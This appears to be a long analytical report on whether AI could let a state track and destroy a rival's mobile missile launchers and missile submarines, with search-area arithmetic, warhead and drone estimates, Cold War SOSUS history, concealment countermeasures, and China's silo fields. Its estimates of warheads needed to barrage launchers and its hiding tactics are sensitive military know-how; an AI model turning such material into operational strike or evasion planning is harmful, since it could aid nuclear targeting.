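Israel had better sensors and more success in June 2025. Three days into the 12-day war, its military claimed it had destroyed more than 120 Iranian launchers, about a third of the total. It later raised the claim to about 200, or roughly half. By Israel's own figures, Iran still had about 200 launchers. Iran fired around 550 ballistic missiles during the war. The heaviest salvoes came in the first days, but a missile killed four people in Beersheba on the last morning.

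Outsiders can count launches much more easily than launchers. Launches may have fallen because Israel had destroyed launchers, because Iran was saving missiles, or because crews were hiding or stuck behind blocked tunnel entrances. The fall is therefore weak evidence for the Israeli count.

Control of the air was a large part of Israel's success. Israel attacked Iranian air defences at the start, and within days its aircraft and drones were operating over western Iran and Tehran, where they could watch likely launch areas and attack launchers as they emerged. The Associated Press reported that Israeli intelligence also used AI to sift data when choosing targets. Nobody has shown publicly how many launchers AI helped to find, so we can't tell how much of the success was due to AI rather than to aircraft overhead.

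Interceptor use in the war that began in February 2026 gives a rough check on how well strikes suppressed the launchers. On the lowest CSIS estimates, American crews used 320 THAAD and SM-3 interceptors in the first 39 days. If they fired two at each missile, they engaged about 160 missiles, not counting those engaged only by Patriot crews or other countries. We cannot tell from this how many launchers survived, because one launcher can fire repeatedly and Iran may have fired most of its missiles early.

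### What would change in a surprise attack

A surprise attack on Russia or China would be harder. Aircraft could not circle over either country beforehand without starting a war, and both have much stronger air defences than Iraq or Iran. In the earlier campaigns, each missile launch revealed a launcher's position, but a disarming strike has to find the launchers before they fire. It also has to hit nearly all of them at once, whereas Israel could destroy half of Iran's launchers, adjust its methods and try again the next day.

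Fetter and Sankaran (2024) argue in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that a long conventional war gives an AI recognition program examples of real launchers and real deception to learn from. The days before a nuclear war probably would not, especially if the rival had never practised its full set of countermeasures in view of satellites.

A nuclear attacker has an easier task in one respect. The crews over Iraq had to see a launcher to bomb it, but a nuclear warhead can destroy one without a direct hit. An attacker who knows roughly where a launcher is can bombard the whole area, if the area is small enough.

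### How quickly the search area grows

A launcher that drives at 50 km/h for 30 minutes can travel 25 km. If it can go in any direction, it may be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π × 25² ≈ 1,960 square kilometres.

The area a launcher could have reached grows with the square of both its speed and the delay, so doubling either one quadruples the area.

Suppose one warhead would wreck any unprotected launcher within 3 km. The table shows the minimum number of warheads the attacker would need for one launcher if it can drive across open ground and if it must stay on a single road.

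| Time since the launcher's position was known | Distance it can travel | Possible area | Warheads, open ground | Warheads, single road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8 km | 218 km² | 8 | 3 |
| 20 minutes | 17 km | 873 km² | 31 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 25 km | 1,963 km² | 70 | 9 |
| 60 minutes | 50 km | 7,854 km² | 278 | 17 |

The open-ground figures are somewhat too low, because circles have to overlap to cover an area without gaps. Heavy launchers usually need roads or firm tracks, so the true number often lies between the two columns. A crossroads at the starting point would roughly double the single-road figure, and a dense road network would bring the number closer to the open-ground figure.

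The delay has three parts:

delay = time since the last image + time to read it and order the strike + flight time of the weapon.

With an image 10 minutes old, 20 minutes to read it and give the order, and a 10-minute flight, the total is 40 minutes and the area is about 3,490 km². If AI cuts the 20 minutes to one, the area shrinks to 960 km², a reduction of more than 70 percent without any new satellites. If the leader then adds enough satellites to get an image every minute, the area falls to about 310 km².

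Even if the attacker had a perfect image instantly, the launcher could drive away during the weapon's 10-minute flight and be anywhere within an area of 218 km². The attacker could shrink that area only with a faster weapon, or with one that could receive new positions in flight and steer towards them.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy suggested that AI might shrink the area to be searched and attacked by orders of magnitude. Speed alone would not achieve that here, because a hundredfold reduction would require a total delay of four minutes, less than half the weapon's flight time. AI would also have to rule out most of the places a launcher could reach, for example by learning its usual routes or identifying bridges too weak to carry it.

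### What radar satellites can see

Ordinary camera satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that Fetter and Sankaran say hold about 30 percent of the time over land. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. In imaging mode, a radar satellite combines echoes from along its path into a detailed picture. In moving-target mode, it detects vehicles by the Doppler shift, the slight change in the echo's frequency caused by their motion. The satellite's own speed causes a much larger shift, so slow vehicles are hard to pick out. When a launcher stops, it disappears from the moving-target data, and an image is needed to tell which parked vehicle it is.

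The Congressional Budget Office studied radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers in 2007. Fetter and Sankaran report its results for constellations of different sizes.

| Satellites | Share of time a given area is in view | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 20–40 percent | 1 metre |
| 88 | 75 percent | 1 metre |
| 300 | 75 percent | 0.1 metre |

The 21 satellites would have taken an average of seven minutes to respond to a request for an image. They would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. Each additional satellite would have cost roughly $1 billion, so the set of 88 would have cost around $100 billion to build and the set of 300 more than $300 billion.

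Commercial radar satellites are now far cheaper than the large ones in the 2007 study. ICEYE, a Finnish company, builds 85 kg satellites for $5–10 million each that can show details as small as 25 cm. But each surveys ground about a hundred times more slowly than a large one, so a leader would need roughly 8,800 of them to match the study's 88. They would cost $44–88 billion in total, which is less than the 2007 design, but the saving is much smaller than the price of one satellite suggests.

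A thousand small satellites would cover ground only about as fast as ten large ones, but they would pass over each place much more often. That would help a leader who already knows where the garrisons and main patrol roads are. SpaceX could launch a thousand of them within weeks if it gave up its other flights, so getting larger radars, better coverage and the factories to build them would delay fielding more than the launches would.

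### Lieber and Press, and MacDonald's reply

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology has brought a "new era of counterforce", a case they summarise in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and they put the chance in 2017 at about 90 percent. As silos become more vulnerable, a state has more reason to hide its missiles. But Lieber and Press think hiding is getting harder too, because radar satellites, drones and ground sensors collect more kinds of signals than in 1991, and computers process them faster.

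Lieber and Press's argument about mobile launchers rests partly on a map-based model of how well sensors could watch North Korea's roads. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, finds the analysis impressive but says it may lead readers to overestimate how vulnerable launchers are. He points to a footnote in which Lieber and Press admit that the results do not carry over directly to Russia or China. China has about 80 times the area of North Korea, and Russia about 140 times.

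Lieber and Press call finding mobile forces a major challenge and expect the most powerful countries to keep forces that can survive an attack. Their evidence is strongest for small nuclear states. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) goes further, arguing that methods developed to find mobile missiles are giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack nuclear deterrent forces.

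In his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, the nuclear scientist Thomas MacDonald modelled the tracking problem in more detail. He designed several radar constellations and ran many randomized simulations to see how often they detected launchers. In his model, he then estimated how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position grew, assigned warheads to cover the areas where the launchers could be, and calculated how many satellites an attack on a strong or a weaker nuclear state would need. He found that tracking would require at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total.

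Those numbers alone would not rule out an attempt by a state that AGI had made much richer. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, puts more weight on countermeasures, many of them cheap or already available. He argues that other scholars underestimate launchers by implicitly assuming that their crews operate them badly. In his analysis, simple changes in how crews operate would be enough to protect the launchers today, and technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future.

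The Chinese arms control specialist Li Bin is more cautious about whether the launchers would survive. His paper *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* examines China's DF-31 missile against a proposed American constellation of radar satellites. Li doubts that the satellites could track the launchers persistently if China took fairly simple precautions, but he does not consider the launchers' survival guaranteed, because the United States has so many warheads. As the table above shows, an attacker with many warheads can tolerate a larger search area.

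### How a rival could hide its launchers

**Short moves.** A launcher can drive between hiding places, such as tunnels, sheds or the undersides of bridges, before anyone can act on an image of it. At 50 km/h, a 5 km move takes six minutes, which is less than the seven minutes the 21 satellites in the 2007 study needed, on average, to respond. Continuous coverage would make this tactic easier to defeat, because the leader could watch the launcher enter its hiding place and strike it there.

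**Netting.** Most imaging radars use wavelengths of a few centimetres, and a metal mesh with much smaller holes reflects them almost like a solid sheet. In Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the rival covers patrol roads with mesh tunnels and adds cloth to block cameras. Pimpale thinks a state could do this within months. But the leader could see the tunnels and bombard them from end to end. At the assumed radius of 3 km, one warhead is enough for 6 km of road, so bombarding 1,000 km of tunnel would take about 170 warheads. Using up an arsenal of 1,700 would take more than 10,000 km of tunnel.

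**Decoys and disguise.** Besides building decoys that look like launchers, a state can disguise its launchers as ordinary trucks. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet programme of the 1980s to build a mobile intercontinental missile that looked from the outside like a common semi-trailer truck and weighed about the same. Hundreds of thousands of these trucks used Soviet roads, and an analyst could not have told them apart from the missile even in the sharpest satellite image. Designing a new missile and launcher would take much longer than building decoys, so disguise is more useful to a state that starts early.

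Decoys also multiply the warheads an attacker needs. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the leader can narrow each one down to a stretch of road that takes nine warheads to cover. The attack needs 900 warheads, or 3,600 if each launcher has three decoys that the leader cannot tell from real launchers.

**Radio silence and false signals.** If several satellites pick up the same radio transmission, they can locate its source. Launcher crews can avoid this by using land lines, lasers or very short transmissions. They could also set up hundreds of false transmitters for every real one, and Fetter and Sankaran note that generative AI could make the false messages hard to distinguish from genuine ones. The weaker state would not need the most advanced AI to generate these messages.

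**Attacks on satellites.** The rival could use jammers or anti-satellite weapons to open a gap in radar coverage, then move its launchers before the gap closed. Because the attack would be provocative, the rival is more likely to try it during a war than in peacetime. If the leader struck without warning, the rival would lose the chance.

The leader would respond to these measures, and its AI might help it respond faster. Pimpale argues that better sensors would push the rival towards sealed tunnels, electric launchers that give off no exhaust, and closed government roads. This system would resemble the shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile and then abandoned. It would be expensive and fixed in place, so the rival would lose much of the benefit of mobile missiles. Over the long run, this is a serious objection to MacDonald's optimism. But it depends on the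 leader forcing the rival through each step before an uncertain attack becomes too risky to launch, and that could take years.

### Better reading and wider coverage

AI could help the search in two ways, and the much quicker one is to analyze data that satellites, aircraft and listening stations already collect. The 80,000 Hours interview says the United States probably has more of this data than its analysts can examine, as well as many images of launchers from military parades. Engineers could use this material to train a program to recognize launchers, then run it on existing computers. Fielding it might take only months, and a rival might see no sign of the work.

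The program would still have to be extremely accurate. If there were 100 launchers among 200,000 similar trucks, wrongly flagging one ordinary truck in a thousand would produce 200 false alarms, twice the number of real launchers. Following vehicles over time would remove many of these errors, since few ordinary trucks return to a missile base, but that requires frequent images.

Missing launchers is as serious a problem. If the leader had a 99 percent chance of knowing where each of the 100 launchers was, and the errors were independent, the chance of knowing where all of them were would be

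0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent.

At 95 percent for each launcher, it would be less than 1 percent. Missile defences could make up for a few misses. Pimpale points out that a mobile launcher carries only one missile, so boost-phase interceptors can handle a surviving launcher much more easily than a submarine that can fire a whole salvo.

Continuous coverage requires far more equipment. Pimpale believes the United States or China could already build a constellation to follow trucks across a whole country. He expects new satellites to take at least a year or two to enter service, even with very capable AI. The United States is developing satellites to replace its older radar aircraft and plans the first launches for 2028. Coverage would grow gradually, so a leader might have a useful partial system before finishing the full constellation.

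The argument from delay is therefore weaker for mobile launchers than for interceptors. The leader could improve its analysis of existing data before the rival noticed, and radar satellites are a proven technology. The rival's main protection is that it can also respond quickly. It can deploy decoys and netting in months and move its launchers out of their bases within hours.

### Launchers in garrison

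Those hours matter because most mobile launchers are not on the road. Pimpale says Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime and would disperse them only in a crisis. This is probably too sweeping for Russia, whose defence ministry regularly announces patrols by mobile missile regiments. But any launcher parked in a known garrison is about as easy to locate as a silo and much easier to damage. The attacker doesn't need a radar constellation to find it, and one or two warheads could destroy a whole base.

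| State of the launchers | What the attacker needs to know | What better AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| In garrison | Which bases are occupied | Little, except confirmation that the launchers are inside |
| Leaving for patrol | Positions within the last few minutes | Quick recognition of preparations to leave |
| Dispersed, with few countermeasures | Frequent positions for nearly all launchers | Faster reading and better tracking |
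| Dispersed, with netting, decoys and short moves | Reliable identification as well as positions | Uncertain without much better sensors |

A state that fears such an attack can keep more launchers on patrol at all times, but this wears out vehicles faster, puts more strain on crews and raises the risk of accidents. The state would also have to make this change before a crisis. Fetter and Sankaran warn that if satellites show the state preparing to disperse its forces, an enemy that expects war may be tempted to attack before they leave.

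## Tracking missile submarines: from SOSUS to underwater drones

A missile submarine in port is about as exposed as a launcher in its garrison, because satellites can photograph it at the pier. Once it dives in the open ocean, it is much harder to find than a launcher on a road. Even so, the US Navy followed Soviet missile submarines for years during the Cold War, using attack submarines and a network of seabed microphones called SOSUS (Sound Surveillance System). The Soviet Union took well over a decade to overcome this advantage, which is evidence against assuming that a threatened state will adapt in time.

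### How the US Navy followed Soviet submarines

Long and Green (2015) explain in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* how SOSUS exploited the way sound bends in the sea. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up farther down as the pressure rises. It bends towards the depth where it travels slowest, so some of it stays in a layer around that depth, called the deep sound channel, and can cross hundreds of kilometres with little loss.

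The Navy began work on SOSUS around 1950, opened the first station in Puerto Rico in 1954, and extended the network through the Atlantic and Pacific over the next decade. Cables carried the sound to shore, where crews looked for the steady tones of propellers and machinery. In July 1962 the station on Barbados became the first in the network to detect a Soviet nuclear submarine, as it crossed the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, according to the Naval Submarine League.

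Early Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the submarines carrying them had to pass through that gap to threaten the United States. A Russian history of the country's nuclear forces, quoted in Rule (2013), *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS*, says the submarines spent a long time travelling between their bases and patrol areas. American submarines could sail straight into the open ocean. Cote (2019) writes that undersea geography partly determines how each side fares.

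SOSUS could locate a Soviet submarine only roughly, so commanders sent an attack submarine to find it and follow it by listening. If the attack submarine lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the target again. In 1978 USS Batfish followed a Yankee-class missile submarine for much of a patrol that covered some 16,000 km. According to the Submarine Force Museum, the Soviet crew made the job easier by often using active sonar and coming to periscope depth twice a day.

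Long and Green argue that most scholars have overestimated how well submarines could hide. The US Navy trailed Soviet missile submarines so often and so closely that it collided with them at least three times in 1970 alone. It kept these operations so secret that even its top-secret documents did not mention them until the late 1970s. Long and Green quote the physicist Richard Garwin, who thought it inconceivable that a navy could secretly trail a whole fleet for long. Similar secrecy could mislead outsiders who trust submarines to stay hidden today.

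### The Soviet response

The blog post *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015) gives three conditions for the Navy's success. Soviet submarines had to stay noisy, their commanders could not know how often the Navy followed them, and the submarines had to keep patrolling in open seas. The Soviet Union changed all three, but at very different speeds.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950 | US Navy begins work on SOSUS |
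| 1954 | First station opens |
| July 1962 | First detection of a Soviet nuclear submarine |
| Late 1967 | John Walker starts selling US Navy secrets |
| 1969 | USS Lapon follows a Yankee submarine for weeks |
| 1972 | First Delta I submarine goes to sea with longer-range missiles |
| 1978 | USS Batfish follows a Yankee submarine in the Atlantic |
| Mid-1980s | Much quieter Delta IV enters service |
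| 1985 | FBI arrests Walker |

Soviet commanders had early hints that the Americans could track their submarines. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet crews heard American aircraft broadcasting their submarines' positions over open radio. Soviet intelligence learned far more from Walker, a U.S. Navy communications specialist whose cipher keys let it read the Navy's messages. Historians generally think this showed Moscow how noisy its submarines were and how closely the Americans followed them.

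The Delta I was the quickest remedy. Its missiles could fly about 7,800 km, so it could threaten the United States from "bastions", seas near the Soviet coast where ships, aircraft and other submarines could protect it. The U.S. Naval Institute (1985) attributes the new submarines and patrol areas partly to Western success in hunting submarines. But Walker's spying cannot explain why Soviet engineers began work on the missile, because they started in 1964, three years before his first delivery.

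Quieter submarines took much longer. Soviet engineers mounted the Delta IV's machinery on a raft that kept vibrations away from the hull, and added sound-absorbing coatings and better propellers. The IUSS-CAESAR Alumni Association's *SOSUS Contribution to the Economic Collapse of the Soviet Union* says these changes cut noise to a third of the Delta III's level. The association represents people who worked on SOSUS, and its claim that the cost helped cripple the Soviet economy probably gives the network too much credit.

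If the Soviet Union noticed the problem in late 1967, when Walker started spying, it took about five years to deploy submarines that could stay near home and about 17 to field quiet ones. Even then, it had to replace its older submarines one by one. American submarines also followed the Soviet ones into the bastions and kept tracking them there. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Navy "could do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines in port and at sea.

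This advantage did not give the United States the ability to disarm the Soviet Union, which kept about three-quarters of its strategic nuclear force on land. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any given time. Britain, with all its warheads on submarines, would have had no other nuclear weapons to rely on if a rival had tracked its submarines this well.

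### Why navies listen for submarines

Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance and light within a few hundred metres at most. Sound travels much farther, so navies rely mainly on sonar. Passive sonar only listens, while active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. However, the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the submarine.

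*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) gives ranges for the main detection methods. Its passive sonar figures come from a Chinese study of how well American equipment would detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa.

| Method | What it detects | Range or main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed by a ship | The submarine's noise | 1–6 km if it moves slowly, 4–49 km if it moves fast |
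| Large seabed array | The submarine's noise | 30–63 km if slow, 52–90 km if fast |
| Active sonar at 10 kHz, Yellow Sea | Echo from the hull | 3.5–5 km |
| Magnetic sensor | Distortion of the Earth's magnetic field | About 1 km |
| Radar satellite | Traces of the wake on the surface | Works best on fast, shallow submarines |
| Laser satellite | Light reflected from the hull | Needs clear skies and a shallow target |

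**Magnetic sensing.** A submarine's distortion of the Earth's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive reaches only about twice as far. Some developers claim that quantum sensors could detect a submarine at 6 km. Extending the range from 1 km to 6 km would take a 216-fold improvement in sensitivity, and the sensor would also pick up more natural disturbances and decoys.

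**Lasers.** A satellite passes over a 10-metre-wide submarine in little more than a thousandth of a second, so its laser would have to fire about 2,000 times a second to hit the submarine with three pulses. At 1 joule per pulse, that takes about 2 kilowatts of laser power, which engineers could probably supply. Clouds are harder to overcome, since they cover 50 to 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait on average.

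**Radar.** A moving submarine disturbs the water, sometimes enough to change how the surface reflects radar. The effect shrinks as the submarine slows or dives deeper, and wind can hide what remains. Stefanick finds no evidence that a radar satellite can reliably detect a missile submarine on a normal patrol, which is slow and deep.

Passive sonar remains the best method, but quieter submarines have shortened its range. Suppose a submarine emits a third of its former sound power. In open water, sound spreads in every direction and weakens with the square of the distance, so a nearby listener's range falls to

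√(1/3) ≈ 58 percent.

In the deep sound channel, sound spreads mainly sideways and weakens only in proportion to distance, so the detection range falls to a third. Quieting therefore hampered SOSUS more than it did the attack submarines that trailed close behind missile submarines.

Better computing can recover part of the loss by averaging the sound over a longer period. With the simplest method, picking up a signal a third as strong takes nine times as long, and the submarine may move away in that time. AI could use more sophisticated methods, but setting them to catch fainter submarines would still raise more false alarms. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can lose its targets however much computing power it has.

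### Finding one submarine and following them all

A moving submarine takes longer to find than a stationary one, because it can slip into an area the searcher has already covered. Stefanick gives an example in which ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. Each attack submarine moves at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 km. The example assumes that the Navy knows roughly which part of the sea each target is in and that nobody interferes with the search.

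Two attack submarines share each 600,000 km² area, and together they sweep 400 km² an hour. They could cover the whole area once in about 63 days. If the target moves at random, the chance of having found it after *t* days is about

1 − e^(−t/63).

This gives about a 95 percent chance of finding any one submarine within 180 days. The chance of finding all five is 77 percent within 180 days and about 10 percent within 60. A search for American submarines would take about ten times as long, because their patrol areas are about ten times as large.

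These figures count each submarine as found even if the Navy later loses it. A disarming strike needs all five positions at the same moment, so it also matters how long each trail lasts and how quickly the searcher can find a lost submarine again. The share of time on the trail is

length of trail ÷ (length of trail + time to find it again).

| Average length of trail | Average time to find it again | Share of time on the trail | Chance of following all five at once |
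|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 days | 33% | 0.4% |
| 180 days | 60 days | 75% | 24% |
| 30 days | 5 days | 86% | 46% |
| 180 days | 5 days | 97% | 87% |

Cutting the time to find a lost submarine from 60 days to 5 helps more than making each trail six times as long. Much of SOSUS's value came from letting the Navy recover lost contacts quickly. A leader could also wait for a time when it was following all five submarines. At 24 percent, such times would add up to almost three months a year, but at 0.4 percent to only about a day and a half.

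The leader could avoid most of the search by detecting and following each submarine as it leaves port, but that is also where the rival can best concentrate its defences. During the Cold War, both sides practised "delousing", in which a navy checks whether anyone is following its own missile submarine. The submarine can also lead a pursuer over hidden sensors on the seabed.

Searching is risky in protected waters. If the rival's sensors are three times as likely to detect the searcher in a given week as the searcher is to detect its target, the rival will detect the searcher first about three times out of four. It can then attack the searcher with mines or torpedoes, or drive it away with active sonar.

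### The case for satellites and drones

Pimpale thinks an attacker would do best to strike in peacetime, when all but a handful of missile submarines are in port. He notes that the submarines are slow and survive mainly because nobody knows where they are. If AI cuts costs as much as he expects, the attacker could afford to search for them with radar satellites, lasers and underwater drones. He estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could be ready to strike in two to five years.

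In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes how satellites might search for faint traces on the surface while drones listen underwater. AI would combine their data with magnetic readings and intercepted messages, so that one weak signal might help confirm another.

Suppose a satellite detects a submarine moving at 10 km/h and an aircraft arrives two hours later. The submarine is now somewhere within 20 km of where it was detected, an area of about 1,260 km². The aircraft could cover that area with a few sonar buoys. An underwater drone moving at 9 km/h could help only if it was already nearby.

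The satellite's detection would have to be reliable, though. If it raised one false alarm per 100,000 km² and scanned 10 million km² every hour, aircraft and drones would have to check 2,400 false alarms a day. AI could dismiss many of them by comparing successive images, if real submarines left a trace often enough to stand out.

Winter-Levy doubts that such a system would work, though he stresses how uncertain any forecast is. Many underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Full coverage would require sensors in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also jam signals, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or use the same kinds of sensors and drones to guard its own submarines.

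Some of these defences exist or are in development. Russia has advertised an underwater drone, Surrogat-V, that can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 km. In 2017 China announced plans to spend about $300 million on underwater surveillance in the South and East China Seas. Noisemakers and drones take much less time to build than a new class of quiet submarine, so once a rival today realised that its submarines needed protecting, it could probably respond faster than the Soviet Union did.

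Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. His main argument is that new technology helps the defender more than the attacker. A navy can maintain sensors near its own coast, connect them by cable and study the local noise for years. An attacker would have to do the same work far from home and in secret.

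Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, also thinks a serious threat is highly unlikely in the coming decades. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* is more pessimistic, and suggests that vulnerable submarines could change states' views on reducing their land- and air-based nuclear forces.

Stefanick's reasons apply to an AGI race better than his 20-year forecast does. He assumes that the United States, China and Russia will improve their sensors at about the same pace, and the AI he discusses is software for sorting sonar signals. A state with AGI might do 20 years of sensor research in far less time, while its rival fell behind. The leading state would still face short detection ranges and background noise, and would have to place its equipment in distant waters.

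### How many drones it would take

Suppose the leader wants to watch 10 million km² of ocean without gaps in time, using drones that detect any submarine within 10 km. Each covers a circle of

π × 10² ≈ 314 km²,

so the leader needs about 32,000 drones. To leave no gaps between the circles, it would need about 20 percent more.

It also needs spares, because drones have to return for fuel and repairs. The total is

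drones on station × (days at sea + days in port) ÷ days on station.

One Chinese study found that a large drone with an advanced power system could travel for 12.5 days at 9.3 km/h, covering about 2,780 km. If its patrol area is 1,000 km from base, it spends 9 days travelling there and back and only 3.5 days on station. With 5 days in port between trips, the leader needs five drones to keep one on station. If a drone could stay at sea for 90 days, with 10 of those days in transit and 20 days in port afterwards, the leader would need only about 1.4 drones for each one on station.

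| Detection radius | Drones on station | Total, 12.5 days at sea | Total, 90 days at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 3.2 million | 16 million | 4.4 million |
| 5 km | 127,000 | 640,000 | 175,000 |
| 10 km | 32,000 | 160,000 | 44,000 |
| 30 km | 3,500 | 18,000 | 4,900 |
| 60 km | 880 | 4,400 | 1,200 |

The detection radius matters most, since doubling it cuts the number of drones needed to a quarter. A 10 km radius is already optimistic for a small drone, because the towed array in the Chinese study detects a slow submarine at 6 km or less. The 30 to 60 km ranges come from seabed arrays far longer than any drone.

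Stefanick estimates a higher number, about 100,000 drones, because he bases it on how far they can signal each other. In his example, each drone follows the submarine for a while and then calls another to take over. If a drone can signal only 10 km, the leader needs one roughly every 10 km in both directions, or one for each 100 km². Greater endurance would not reduce this number. Even signaling 10 km would take a loud sound that the submarine might hear.

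Smaller areas need far fewer drones. If each drone can detect submarines within a 10 km radius, covering 3 million km² of Russian or Chinese home waters takes about 9,500 drones on station, and a single line across the 250 km Miyako Strait takes 13. But Chinese submarines do not have to pass through the strait if their missiles can reach their targets from home waters.

### How long naval drones take to build

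Recent programmes suggest how soon a leader could have its first drones. Sea Hunter is a 40-metre American ship that can sail without a crew. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, intended it to follow quiet diesel submarines for months at a time. Orca is a 26-metre American submarine drone, designed mainly to lay mines. Ghost Shark is a smaller Australian submarine drone for surveillance and strike missions.

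| Drone | Programme begins | Contract to build | First vehicle | Time from programme start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Hunter | 2010 | August 2012 | January 2016 | About 6 years |
| Orca | September 2017 | February 2019 | December 2023 (test vehicle) | 6¼ years |
| Ghost Shark | May 2022 | May 2022 | April 2024 (prototype) | About 2 years |

Ghost Shark took less time to develop partly because its maker, Anduril, already had a smaller drone to build on. Water fills most of the hull, so engineers did not have to design one large shell to withstand the pressure. Anduril and the Australian government shared the cost, and naval staff and government scientists worked with the company's engineers instead of giving them a long list of fixed requirements.

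Boeing also based Orca on an earlier drone, but made major changes to suit the US Navy and had trouble with the batteries. In 2022 congressional auditors reported that Orca was at least three years late and 64 percent over its original cost estimate. They found that the Navy had not required Boeing to show it was ready to start building.

AI might have prevented some of Orca's delay by finding design problems earlier. Ghost Shark shows that a good team could save years even without AGI. No public evidence shows that either drone can follow a nuclear missile submarine. Sea Hunter became an experimental ship instead of a working submarine tracker.

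Building enough of them would be a much larger task. In September 2025 Australia ordered "dozens" of Ghost Sharks over five years for A$1.7 billion, with the first due in January 2026. If the order comes to 50, the factory will average ten a year. To put 32,000 drones on station in five years, a leader would have to build 6,400 a year, which is 640 times as many and about twice the number of satellites Starlink built in 2025. If it took five drones to keep one on station, the leader would have to build about ten times as many as Starlink did, and would also need bases and support ships that would be difficult to hide.

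### Better use of existing sonar

A leader could start much sooner by improving the sonar it already has. Of the technologies Sanchez examined, only AI for processing passive sonar improved detection, and he expects the gains to be gradual. But the Navy could install this software on attack submarines and seabed arrays within months, and a rival might not notice. If only a few missile submarines were at sea, even a modest improvement could help the Navy stay close to each one.

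The number of attack submarines would then become the main limit. The United States had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 but 50 in 2022. Stefanick's example would use 20 of them, ten against Russia and ten against China. In a crisis, the Navy would also want attack submarines to protect aircraft carriers and defend Taiwan.

Their targets are also becoming quieter. An American general said in 2021 that Russia's newest cruise-missile submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones, and Stefanick thinks Russia's newest missile submarines may be approaching that level. Horowitz (2026), in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, calls China's current undersea expansion arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. Each attack submarine the United States added to keep up would take more than six years to build at the present pace.

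## What a rival can see: China's silo fields and the US warhead fuze

How much warning a rival gets of a new weapon depends partly on whether satellites can photograph the work. A new attack submarine spends years in a visible shipyard, but new sonar software changes nothing that would show up in an image. China dug hundreds of missile silos in open desert, and outside analysts found them within months. When the United States gave its most common submarine warhead a fuze that made it far more dangerous to silos, the public barely noticed for eight years.

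### How analysts found the silos

China began digging near Yumen, in Gansu province, in March 2020. The Washington Post's *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021) revealed the site on 30 June 2021, based on work by the researchers Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth. In *Chinese ICBM Silos* (2021), they counted 120 silos under construction. China had only about 20 in service at the time.

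Analysts recognized the silo field at Yumen by its dome-shaped shelters, which China puts over its silos during the most sensitive work. They had already seen the same domes at a missile training area, where silo parts lay in the open beside them. Round pits were visible at some of the Yumen sites without domes. The silos were about 3 km apart in a grid, and trenches ran from what looked like control centres to groups of ten silos.

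The analysts also needed images that covered a wide area. The field is about 700 square miles, and a sharp satellite photo covers only about 30, so they would have needed more than 20 such photos and a reason to point the satellite there. Planet, an American company, photographed the whole area almost daily in enough detail to show a dome. Even so, Lewis and Eveleth missed the digging done in 2020 until they went back through older images.

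Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, then found a second field near Hami. The group's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reports that only 14 domes were up, but the grid's outline had room for about 110 silos. A US Air Force research institute revealed a third field, near Ordos, on 12 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. The start dates and silo counts below come from Kristensen and Korda (2021).

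| Field | Digging began | Public disclosure | Notice time | Silos expected in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | 30 June 2021 | About 15 months | 120 |
| Hami | February 2021 | 26 July 2021 | About 5 months | 110 |
| Ordos | April or May 2021 | 12 August 2021 | 3–4 months | 40 |

Most of the digging at Yumen took place after February 2021, so the analysts found the field only about four months after the main work began. They found the other two fields quickly, partly because they now knew what to look for.

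China may have made its silos easy to find. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025) reports speculation that China meant outsiders to find the Hami field, because it lies near a "re-education" camp that they were already watching. Work that a state wanted to hide might be harder to find.

Early notice also leaves limited time to respond. The Federation of American Scientists judges in *STRATCOM Says China Has More ICBM Launchers Than The United States* that most of the Hami silos might have been complete by October 2022, about 20 months after digging began. Outsiders therefore had about 15 months between discovery and possible completion, too little for a response that takes several years.

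### What the US government already knew

American intelligence probably knew about the silos before the public did. After the Hami disclosure, US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, wrote that "the public has discovered what we have been saying all along", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* (2021). Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* infers that the command had probably known about the sites for a long time.

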